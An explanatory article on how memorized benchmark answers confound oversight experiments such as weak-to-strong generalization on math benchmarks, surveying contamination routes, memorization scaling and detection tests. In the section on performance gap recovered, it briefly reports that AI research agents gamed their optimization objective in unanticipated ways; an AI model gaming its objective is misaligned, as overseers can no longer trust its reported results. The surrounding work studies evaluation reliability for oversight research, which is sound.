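# Memorized benchmark answers as a confound in math-based oversight experiments

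## Oversight experiments on math problems and why memorized answers matter to them

Memorized benchmark answers are a possible source of error in experiments on how people might oversee very capable AI systems. In these experiments, researchers give a strong language model poor supervision, such as error-ridden labels from a smaller model, and measure how well it then does on problems whose answers the researchers know. Many of these problems come from school mathematics and math competitions, and many have been on the web for years along with their solutions. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, a first stage of training on large amounts of text, much of it from the web. A model may therefore have seen a test problem and its answer before the experiment began. If it gets that problem right, the score alone does not show whether the supervision brought out mathematical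 ability or a memorized answer.

### Supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor

Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate outputs and training the models to produce more of the kind rated highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. It breaks down, in their example, when an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code, because no human rater could say with confidence whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) went further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, stating that good human supervision is difficult or impossible to get for superhuman models. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving a model a good training signal when its outputs are hard to assess.

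An experiment that modeled this directly would run into the same difficulty, since nobody could grade the outcome. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore substituted a small model for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman system. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can grade the results. They first train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes. Then they train the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels and use its score, called the strong ceiling, to estimate how well the large model can do the task.

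The large models beat their small teachers on language tasks, on chess puzzles and, to a lesser extent, at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, although a model that simply imitated its teacher would copy the mistakes too and do no better. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of the task, so the weak labels only need to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Elicitation here means getting a model to show knowledge or skill it already has, by prompting or training.

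A related design keeps the human labels correct but restricts them to easy problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, because hard questions are costly to label and the labels are often wrong. For grade-school math, easy problems were those with two- or three-step solutions, and hard problems took six or more steps. If training on easy problems alone improves a model on hard ones (easy-to-hard generalization), human supervisors might need to check only the work they understand. Hase and colleagues also suspect elicitation is the explanation, with easy examples bringing out latent knowledge and skills regardless of how hard the test question is. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ran a version on competition problems and contrasted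 it with the work of Burns and colleagues. The supervisor in Burns and colleagues' setup gives unreliable labels on hard tasks, while the one in the easy-to-hard setup is reliable but provides only the questions for hard tasks.

Other experiments weaken the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried rewards on very few problems, rewards with errors, and substitute rewards that need no answer key. They were motivated by the common concern that good reward signals get harder to build as models improve. Researchers also remain interested in the weak-to-strong setup, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls a "workhorse" for research on imperfect supervision.

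### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarized each weak-to-strong experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose a test has 500 problems. The weak supervisor solves 200 of them (40%), the strong model trained on correct labels solves 400 (80%), and the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels solves 300 (60%). PGR is then (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, so weak supervision closed half the gap. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels did no better than the supervisor, and 1 means that those labels worked as well as correct ones.

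On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically got a PGR of about 0.5 for GPT-4 with a teacher at roughly the level of GPT-2, and nearly 0.8 after adding a term to the training objective that favors confident predictions. In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on promising published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Agents running on the company's Claude model then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Anthropic also reported that the agents gamed the objective in ways the researchers had not anticipated. It matters a good deal what PGR measures when people or agents optimize it this hard.

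### The math benchmarks

Unlike the original weak-to-strong study, other oversight studies ask their models to write out solutions to math problems, and they draw those problems from a handful of public sets.

GSM8K is the easiest of these benchmarks. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human writers compose word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve with basic arithmetic. The writers were supposed to invent the problems rather than scrape them, so most of the problems were presumably new to the web in 2021. They have been in a public code repository since then, with full solutions.

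MATH is harder, and its problems were already public when the dataset was released. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) drew them from decades of American high-school competitions. The problems span seven subjects and are rated for difficulty from 1 to 5, which makes the set useful for easy-to-hard experiments. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 6.9% right, while a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%.

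MATH-500 is a by-product of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers needed more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training set and kept the remaining 500, picked uniformly at random, for testing. They published the training set, so anyone who trains on it trains on solutions to most of the original MATH test. This is fine so long as they test only on the 500.

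Other test problems come directly from math competitions. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which date back to 1950, according to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*. Students who do well on the AMC 10 or AMC 12 go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose questions the MAA describes as much more difficult. AI researchers build test sets from past competitions but do not always select the same problems. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses 40 AMC problems from 2023, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of 83 AMC problems.

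| Benchmark | Published | Size | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | October 2021 | about 8,500 (7,500 training, 1,000 test) | a number at the end of a worked solution |
| MATH | March 2021 | 12,500 (7,500 training, 5,000 test) | a number or expression in a box |
| MATH-500 | May 2023 | 500 from the MATH test set | as in MATH |
| AMC 10 and AMC 12 | yearly, now in November | 25 questions per paper | multiple choice |
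| AIME | yearly since 1983, recently in February | 15 questions per paper, 30 a year from two papers | a whole number from 0 to 999 |

Each year's AIME set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. The MAA plans to hold a single AIME each year from 2027, which will halve the supply of new questions.

All these sets make grading easy and certain. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed formatting rules (fractions in lowest terms, for example) so that a program can compare the boxed answer with the key, and no expert or second model has to judge the solution. Blind guessing is also a minor concern, at least on the AIME, where a random guess is right once in a thousand tries. Such problems are close to ideal for experiments about supervisors who cannot check the work, because the experimenter can check it perfectly.

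Unfortunately, a short unique answer is also easy to publish, copy and store. The Art of Problem Solving website (AoPS), where competitors discuss past papers, hosts many such answers. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) drew 6,469 competition problems from it, with 14,223 solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that many MATH problems are available there too. Model developers want this text because worked solutions are good material for teaching a model mathematics, so training data and standard benchmarks draw on the same source. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes a training set of 540,000 problems from the AoPS forums.

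Benchmark problems are hard to filter out of training data. Lightman and colleagues used string matching to try to remove all MATH problems from a body of mathematical text before training on it, but said they could not strongly guarantee success because people post reworded versions that string matching misses. Another option is to test on recent competitions. *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for language agents, uses the AIME papers of 6 and 12 February 2025 partly to avoid memorized answers. It notes that the protection holds for models whose training data stops before those dates, a condition that becomes harder to meet as newer models are released. Older sets are still in use, and *Dissecting Failure Dynamics* reports on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

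### Recall, skill and the final answer

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. The model may retain none of this material. *Recall* means producing an answer because that problem, or a near copy of it, was in the training data. *Skill* is the ability to solve comparable problems that were not in the training data. A model can both recall the answer to a problem and have the skill to solve it.

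Wu and colleagues use the example of a MATH-500 problem that asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. A skilled solver would see that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24. The divisors of 24 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, and leaving out 1 gives seven. A model that has memorized the problem can output 7 without this reasoning, and the grading program marks both correct because it compares only the final answers.

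A written solution does not necessarily show whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it, because a model can reproduce memorized reasoning as well as answers. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of the problem, up to "n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question word for word, wrote out a solution and arrived at 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, continued the same opening with a different question. Changing the exponent would be more informative, if the new exponent changes the answer. The correct answer for 2³⁶ is 8, so a model that repeats 7 gets it wrong, but the answer for 2³⁰ is still 7, so that change would not reveal memorization.

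When the answer key is wrong, a model's final answer can sometimes suggest memorization by itself. Cobbe and colleagues print three sample problems from GSM8K, including one about 36 sodas at a party of six. Three guests drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 and gets 11. A model that answers 11 might have made the same mistake independently, but it more likely recalled the answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the dataset has such serious errors, so researchers have few chances to detect memorization this way.

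In a weak-to-strong experiment, the weak supervisor might answer 8 to the problem about 2²⁴ because it fails to exclude n = 1. If the strong model answers 7 after training on that supervisor's labels for other problems, PGR goes up by 1/200 in the example above, where the gap was 200 problems. The flawed labels may have drawn out the strong model's skill at number theory, or they may have trained it to answer competition problems in the expected format, which led it to repeat a stored 7. Both explanations predict the same score on this problem and on every other problem whose answer the model has stored. Memorization is therefore a confound, because a rise in score after weak supervision fits either explanation equally well. Wu and colleagues faced the same two explanations when they asked why random rewards raise some models' math scores.

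Getting a strong model to recall a memorized answer is a form of elicitation, since the model had the answer and the method got it out. But people will want help from superhuman systems on questions that nobody has answered, where the training data contains no solution. A method that works by triggering recall would not help with those questions, however high its PGR on MATH-500. Burns and colleagues raised a broader version of this concern, which they called pretraining leakage.

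Lightman and colleagues could not rule out that contamination had inflated their MATH scores somewhat, but they expected it to affect all the methods they compared in much the same way, which would leave the ranking intact. This assumption is reasonable for their study, because their large-scale comparison had different reward models choose among solutions from the same generator. It is less safe for elicitation experiments, where the methods being compared act on the strong model itself and may differ in how many memorized answers they bring out.

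## How a solution seen in training becomes a correct answer

A published solution can raise a test score only if it gets into the training data, the model retains some of it through later training, and the model recalls it when given the problem again. Contamination often has no effect because one of these steps fails. The outcome depends heavily on how many copies the model sees and when it sees them, and also on how researchers fine-tune the model and sample its answers.

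### Routes into the training data

The simplest route is for the training data to contain a copy of the test set. *Gaperon* (2025), a study of English-French language models, notes that some benchmark questions may be on the web together with their answers. Copies can also enter the training data after pretraining. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Outsiders could find this error because the Olmo team publishes its training data, but they could not have done so for most other models. The team reports ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

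String matching misses more than reworded problems. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists solution fragments, records of discussions and synthetic data as material that can still point a model to the right answer. The paper supports this list with an argument rather than a count, but the list fits competition mathematics well, because a filter that searches for a problem's wording will miss a forum reply that contains only the solution.

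Contamination through synthetic data is the hardest kind to detect. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) trained a small model on exercises from a frontier model and tested it partly on problems adapted from public sources. Those sources might have been in the small model's pretraining data. They might also have been in the frontier model's training data, and the exercises it wrote could then have included memorized content. A third test set was private, which ruled out both routes. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 5.7 points on the private set and by 5.6 and 5.9 points on the two public ones, so contamination probably did not cause the gains. It could still have raised the public scores by the same amount before and after training.

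Other researchers have created this route on purpose. For *Data Laundering* (2024), they trained a teacher model on benchmark questions, trained a student to imitate the teacher on unrelated datasets, and then tested the student on the original benchmark. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that benchmark knowledge can reach a student even through meaningless number sequences. The student's data then contains no benchmark problem in any wording, so it is uncontaminated in the strict sense. It would count as contaminated under the broader definition in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), which covers any leaked information that signals a correct label.

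### How many copies it takes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each training step makes the token that came next a little more probable. A single pass over a solution has a small effect, and repetition adds to it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how much repetition a model needs to learn MATH solutions. They trained models of 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters from scratch on filtered web text. For each size, they trained separate models with different numbers of copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions, from 0 to 3,162. The copies replaced web text, so the amount of training text stayed the same for each model size.

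Models that had seen up to about 10 copies scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues then altered the problems in two ways, either rewording them with the same numbers or changing only the numbers, and therefore the answers. Scores on both versions fell to between 0 and 0.04%, the level of the uncontaminated models, even for models trained on 316 copies of the originals. These models needed the exact text of a problem to write out its solution.

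The work also revealed a bug in a widely used scoring program, which had marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as incorrect. The program's developers fixed the bug in August 2025. MATH scores it produced before then may be too low, regardless of what the models had memorized.

### The loss law

Test scores hide the early stages of memorization, so Schaeffer and colleagues also tracked the loss on the reference solutions. This is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. For each number of copies *R* they fitted a curve relating the loss to the computing power *C* used in pretraining:

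$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as *C* grows, leaving *E(R)*, the irreducible error. On this fit, no amount of computing power brings a model's error below *E(R)*. Without contamination, *E* was 3.594, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 2.7%. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347, equivalent to about 97%.

Almost all the contaminated models had an actual loss below 3.594, including most of those trained on a single copy. If the curve holds, a clean model of this kind would predict the MATH solutions less well than a small model trained on them once, even with an "infinite" amount of compute, as Schaeffer and colleagues put it.

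The result is striking but easy to overinterpret. The clean curve is based on five models spanning about a hundredfold range of compute, and the claim extrapolates it to infinite compute. The clean models were also trained on hardly any text resembling MATH. One copy of the test set contains 5,000 solutions in the same notation and format, so training on the other 4,999 should make any one of them more predictable. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss of clean models too, which suggests familiarity with the format explains part of the drop. Including one copy of the test set also did not improve the scores. A lower loss means the model assigns the correct solution a higher probability, but it may still be far from able to write that solution.

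### Temperature and solution length

To reproduce a memorized solution, a model has to get through it token by token, and the risks of going off track multiply. If every token had a loss of 0.01, a 100-token solution would survive with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, and a 400-token solution with probability e⁻⁴, or 2%. In practice the loss falls as the solution goes on, because each correct token gives the model more of the memorized text to continue from. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most models the loss at token *t* follows *E* + *A t*^(−α), with new values of *E* and α fitted along the solution. Adding up the losses gives the probability of getting through *T* tokens:

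$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

When *E* is well above zero, every token carries a fixed minimum risk of error, so the model almost never completes a long solution. When *E* is near zero and α is at most 1, the risk falls with each token, but the total risk keeps growing, so a long enough solution still fails. If α is above 1 instead, the risk falls fast enough that the total stays finite, and the model can recite a solution of any length. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this last pattern at high contamination and called it deterministic lock-in.

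Raising the sampling temperature can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable token. At 0 it never does, and higher settings make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. With 1,000 copies in the training data, going from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of 40, down to the level of uncontaminated models, while with 10 copies or fewer the factor was about 2. The drop was larger for longer solutions. For the largest model at 316 copies, the same increase reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

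Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" for contamination. That seems too strong for the models in oversight experiments. The models Schaeffer and colleagues tested had no other way to reach an answer once they lost the memorized text. A capable model that departs from a memorized solution might continue with its own reasoning, or remember the final answer and work toward it. The experiment also included no capable, uncontaminated model, so it doesn't show how much high temperature lowers accuracy when a model can solve the problems itself.

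### Dilution and recovery

Most contaminated text is followed by other training text. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, adding only new text. The loss on MATH fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, where copies of the benchmark now made up a smaller share of the data.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, had found the same with a mix of seven benchmarks on which a model picks among given completions. They measured training length against the Chinchilla amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. For a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at twice that amount of training but had no measurable effect at 15 times. They also gave OLMo-7B four copies partway through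 its training, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase was gone.

Timing also affects whether a model remembers test questions. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with test questions and other marked text inserted at different stages. When the text was inserted only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memory of it. When it was inserted only in the last quarter, the model remembered it better than when the same text was spread over the whole run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models forget contaminated questions as training continues. Questions with 144 copies kept a significant advantage, but the researchers suspect that differences between the groups of questions caused this, not contamination.

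The advantage from seeing test answers in training can also fade and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four existing models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained them on 25 billion more tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K test set in the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same on GSM8K as clean versions. They then trained both versions on GSM8K's separate training problems, by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions) or by reinforcement learning. In all but one case, the contaminated models then outscored the clean ones by more than 2 points, and the largest gap was 4. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the models had kept the leaked information even when their scores no longer showed it.

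These gaps are small. By the paper's own formula, a comparison on a test of this size has a margin of error of almost 4 points in either direction at middling accuracy, not counting variation between training runs. No single gap proves much, so the argument depends on nearly all of them pointing the same way. The pattern still deserves attention because an elicitation experiment normally includes a round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A check that finds no sign of contamination in the pretrained model could miss effects that reappear after that round.

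After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on GSM8K. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSM-Plus, a set of edited GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim read this as a sign of more general learning, but the edited problems are near copies of the originals, so recall could have helped there too.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems lowered the test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10, and raised it above that. On problems with changed numbers, however, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were apparently learning some mathematics while losing their memorized solutions, and in models this small the loss of those solutions had the larger effect on test loss. These results are compatible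 with those of Kocyigit and Yildirim, who used five copies, which is within the range where fine-tuning lowered the test loss. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a drop in test score after fine-tuning may therefore be a good sign that contamination is affecting the score less.

### What small models can show about large ones

The figure of 100 copies should not be applied to the models in oversight studies. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's. It would take over 200,000 copies to make up 2% of the 15 trillion tokens reportedly used to train Llama 3 70B.

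Large models need a much smaller share than that. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, with the same 7 billion tokens of training text, four copies raised the score of a 124-million-parameter model by 5 percentage points and that of a 1.6-billion-parameter model by 20. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models memorized from fewer copies than their 1-billion-parameter models. But developers also train large models on far more text, which dilutes each copy. Nobody has measured how these two effects balance for competition problems in a current model.

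The threshold also depends on the length of the text the model has to produce. In Wei and colleagues' models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, a trivia benchmark with short answers. A full MATH solution is much longer than a PopQA answer, but an AIME answer has at most three digits, so a model could plausibly memorize the answer to a problem long before it could recite the solution.

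The biggest gap is in skill. Without contamination, the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study solve practically no MATH problems, so nearly every correct answer from a contaminated model is recall. This makes the measurement unusually clean, but the study cannot show what happens when a model both remembers a problem and has a fair chance of solving it, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In such models, repetition should still strengthen memory, fresh text should still weaken it, and long recitations should still be fragile when sampled at high temperature. It is less certain that their performance would also collapse on reworded problems.

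### Recall that survives rewording

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested larger models and found that recall did survive. Each task has an arbitrary code, called the key, and four possible values. A private registry records which value belongs to the key. The task contains no clue to the right value, so a model that has not seen the registry has only a 25% chance of guessing it. A program inserts the value the model chooses into a database query or a Python function and checks whether the result behaves correctly.

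Singh split the 2,048 tasks in half and trained two adapters for each model and type of task. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays the same. Adapter A learned the registry entries for one half and adapter B learned those for the other, so each task was familiar to only one adapter. Comparing the two adapters on the same task controls for its difficulty, and both had the same amount of training. Oversight studies could use the same crossover design.

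The effects below are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between the adapter that had seen a task's entry and the one that had not.

| Model | Type of task | Exact task | Reworded | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | database query | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | database query | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

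The restructured versions rename the tables, columns or data fields. All twelve effects are statistically clear. Rewording made almost no difference, and restructuring reduced the effect in two of the four cases. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size, which depends on settings such as the sampling temperature (0.7 in three cases and 1.8 in the other) and the strength at which Singh applied the adapters.

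The disagreement with Schaeffer and colleagues probably comes mainly from the kind of secret. Singh's key and the correct value stay the same in every version of a task, so a model can ignore the wording and use the key to look up the value. A MATH problem has no such key, so rewording it removes most of the cue. Changing the numbers also makes the stored answer wrong, and *LeakScale* has no equivalent of that test.

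Other differences have the same effect. Singh's models only had to choose among four values, so a slight preference shows up in the score, while Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to write a whole solution. Each registry entry appeared 64 times in a final round of training that rewarded only the answer, with no later text to dilute it. Models with 7 or 31 billion parameters are also much better than a model with 344 million at recognizing the same question in two wordings.

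*Hubble* helps to separate these explanations because Wei and colleagues inserted different kinds of information into the same models. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could supply the personal details in response to new prompts, but training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, did not enable them to answer the original questions. The kind of information therefore matters even when model size and training are equal, and even a model with 8 billion parameters may fail on a reworded version of a test question it has memorized. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on a paraphrased test memorize the paraphrase rather than the original.

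Many competition problems are ordinary text without distinctive features, but some contain a feature as distinctive as Singh's keys. Someone who rewords the question about 2²⁴ and perfect *n*th powers will probably keep 2²⁴, and that number alone might be enough for a large model to recall the answer, 7. A correct answer to a reworded problem is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a correct answer to a problem that has been changed to have a different answer.

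### Soft contamination

Training text can also help a model when it matches a test problem in substance but shares almost none of its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call these matches semantic duplicates and call training on them soft contamination. They define semantic duplicates fairly broadly, as training examples that pose the same task, pose a more general task that includes it, or contain the insight needed to solve it.

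The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program first picked out the passages most similar in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. Every test problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. These figures are lower bounds, because the search covered so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some matches that human annotators had identified. Standard filters removed few of the duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

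Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both the seen and unseen halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the unseen half, while semantic duplicates added 9 and 7. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and in one version they lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on non-duplicate passages about similar topics gave no real gain on any of the three benchmarks.

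A more realistic test used ordinary fine-tuning data with duplicates mixed in at the rate estimated for Olmo 3, which was 4 per 10,000 examples for each test item. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than models trained without the duplicates. Although the rate for each item was low, duplicates of 125 test items together made up 5% of the training examples, and the models went through them ten times. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a drop in the score of the model trained without duplicates.

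Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to mean a gain that reaches unseen items from the same benchmark but not a related benchmark. Their evidence that the gain doesn't reach related benchmarks is weaker. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it throughout. For MBPP, the gain did carry over, and accuracy on another set of programming problems rose from 55% to 67%. A stronger model wrote the worked reasoning for the initial fine-tuning experiments, so Olmo 3 may have partly learned a better method for that kind of problem.

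None of these is a math benchmark, and the rate for MATH or the AIME could be quite different. But competition problems come in recurring types, so semantic duplicates are probably common there too. A model that improves on an unseen problem in this way is not recalling its answer, and the gain counts as skill, though perhaps a narrow one. Such gains still make a model's score on a benchmark less reliable, even after the test problems it has seen are removed.

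## Tests for whether a model has seen a problem

Researchers who run an oversight experiment rarely have the strong model's training data, so most tests for contamination look for signs of it in the model's behavior. The tests differ in what they count as a sign, and two recent audits that used different tests reached different conclusions about whether Meta's Llama models have seen MATH. Even clear evidence that a model has seen a problem doesn't show that seeing it raised the model's score.

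### Searching the training data

The most direct test requires access to the training text. A program breaks each benchmark problem into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and searches the training text for them. The matching documents show a researcher what leaked and where it came from. A small *n* flags stock phrases such as "how many positive integers", while a large *n* misses lightly edited copies. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that well-known searches of the training data for GPT-3 and of the C4 web corpus used different values of *n* and different rules for cleaning the text, so their results are not directly comparable.

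This search misses reworded copies, as do the string-matching filters that developers use. It also cannot be done for Llama or for Alibaba's Qwen models, which many math experiments use, because their developers have not published the training data.

### Completing a truncated problem

Wu and colleagues used a test that requires only the ability to prompt the model. They cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and had the model continue, always picking the most probable next token. The partial-prompt completion rate is the share of problems for which the continuation matches the missing text exactly. Partial-prompt answer accuracy is the share for which the continuation contains the correct final answer, whether or not the model restored the question. The table gives both percentages for prompts containing the first 60% of each problem.

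| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes | Llama3.1-8B completes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers | Llama3.1-8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 | 43.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

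Mathematical skill cannot explain the Qwen completions, since being good at number theory doesn't help anyone guess how a question was worded. The dates also suggest memorization. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and the model completed six of the 30 AIME problems from that year but none of the 30 from 2025. Given only 40% of each problem, it completed 39.2% of MATH-500, which I take as strong evidence that it saw much of that benchmark in training. A benchmark can be public for years without this happening, though. The model completed almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

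A model can also complete text it never saw. With 80% of each problem shown, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished five of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama3.1-8B finished three, although both models are older than the exam. AIME questions often end with a stock request, such as finding m + n when m/n is a fraction in lowest terms, so the last fifth can be easy to predict. No model in the audit completed an AIME 2025 problem from 60% of its text, so a test with the 60% cutoff is much less likely to count a predictable ending as memorized.

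Answer accuracy is harder to interpret. Llama's 2.4% on truncated MATH-500 problems is weak evidence that it hadn't seen them, because it answered only 1.6% correctly even with the full text. The chat versions make a fairer comparison because both can answer complete questions. With 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 31.2% correctly and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 15.0%. That difference is still large, but much smaller than the difference between 53.6% and 2.4%.

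A model can also answer a truncated problem correctly without having stored the answer, by remembering the rest of the question and then solving it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 from the full text, and it restored 54.6% of the truncated questions exactly. If it solved those restored questions at the same 72.2% rate, it would get about 39% of the truncated problems right (0.546 × 0.722). It actually got 53.6% right. Stored answers could explain the extra 14 or so points, but so could questions that the model restored almost word for word, or a tendency to remember easier problems.

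### Hidden memories in chat models

Failure to complete a problem is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen it. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on the next generation of models, Qwen3, and found similar contamination in the base models, which have no chat training. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems. Their chat versions completed only 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4%, and none of the AMC or AIME 2024 problems.

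The chat versions came from those base models, so they were exposed to the same pretraining text, but further training had made them much less likely to recite it. They still correctly answered between 21% and 25% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, which the completion rate alone would not suggest. An experimenter who tested only the chat version of Qwen3-14B would find a completion rate not far above Llama's and might wrongly conclude that MATH-500 was safe to use.

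The prompt format also affects the result. When Wu and colleagues wrapped the truncated problems in Qwen's official chat template, the answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. A contamination test should therefore use several formats, including the one used in the experiment, and should also cover the base model where one is available.

### Confidence after an added example

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) doesn't require the model to write anything. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measured how probable a model finds the text of a problem, first alone and then after another problem from the same benchmark. For each problem *x*, they computed

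$$\Delta(x) = \log p_{\text{with example}}(x) - \log p_{\text{alone}}(x)$$

where each term is an average over the tokens of *x*. The CoDeC score is the percentage of problems for which Δ is negative, meaning that the added example made the model less confident.

The idea is that an example from an unfamiliar benchmark teaches the model something about the benchmark's style and format, which raises its confidence. A model that has trained on the benchmark already knows the style, and the extra text disturbs its memory of the exact wording. Zawalski and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose training data is public. Adding a GSM8K problem raised the model's confidence on another GSM8K problem it had not seen, while adding a physics abstract lowered its confidence on another abstract from its training data.

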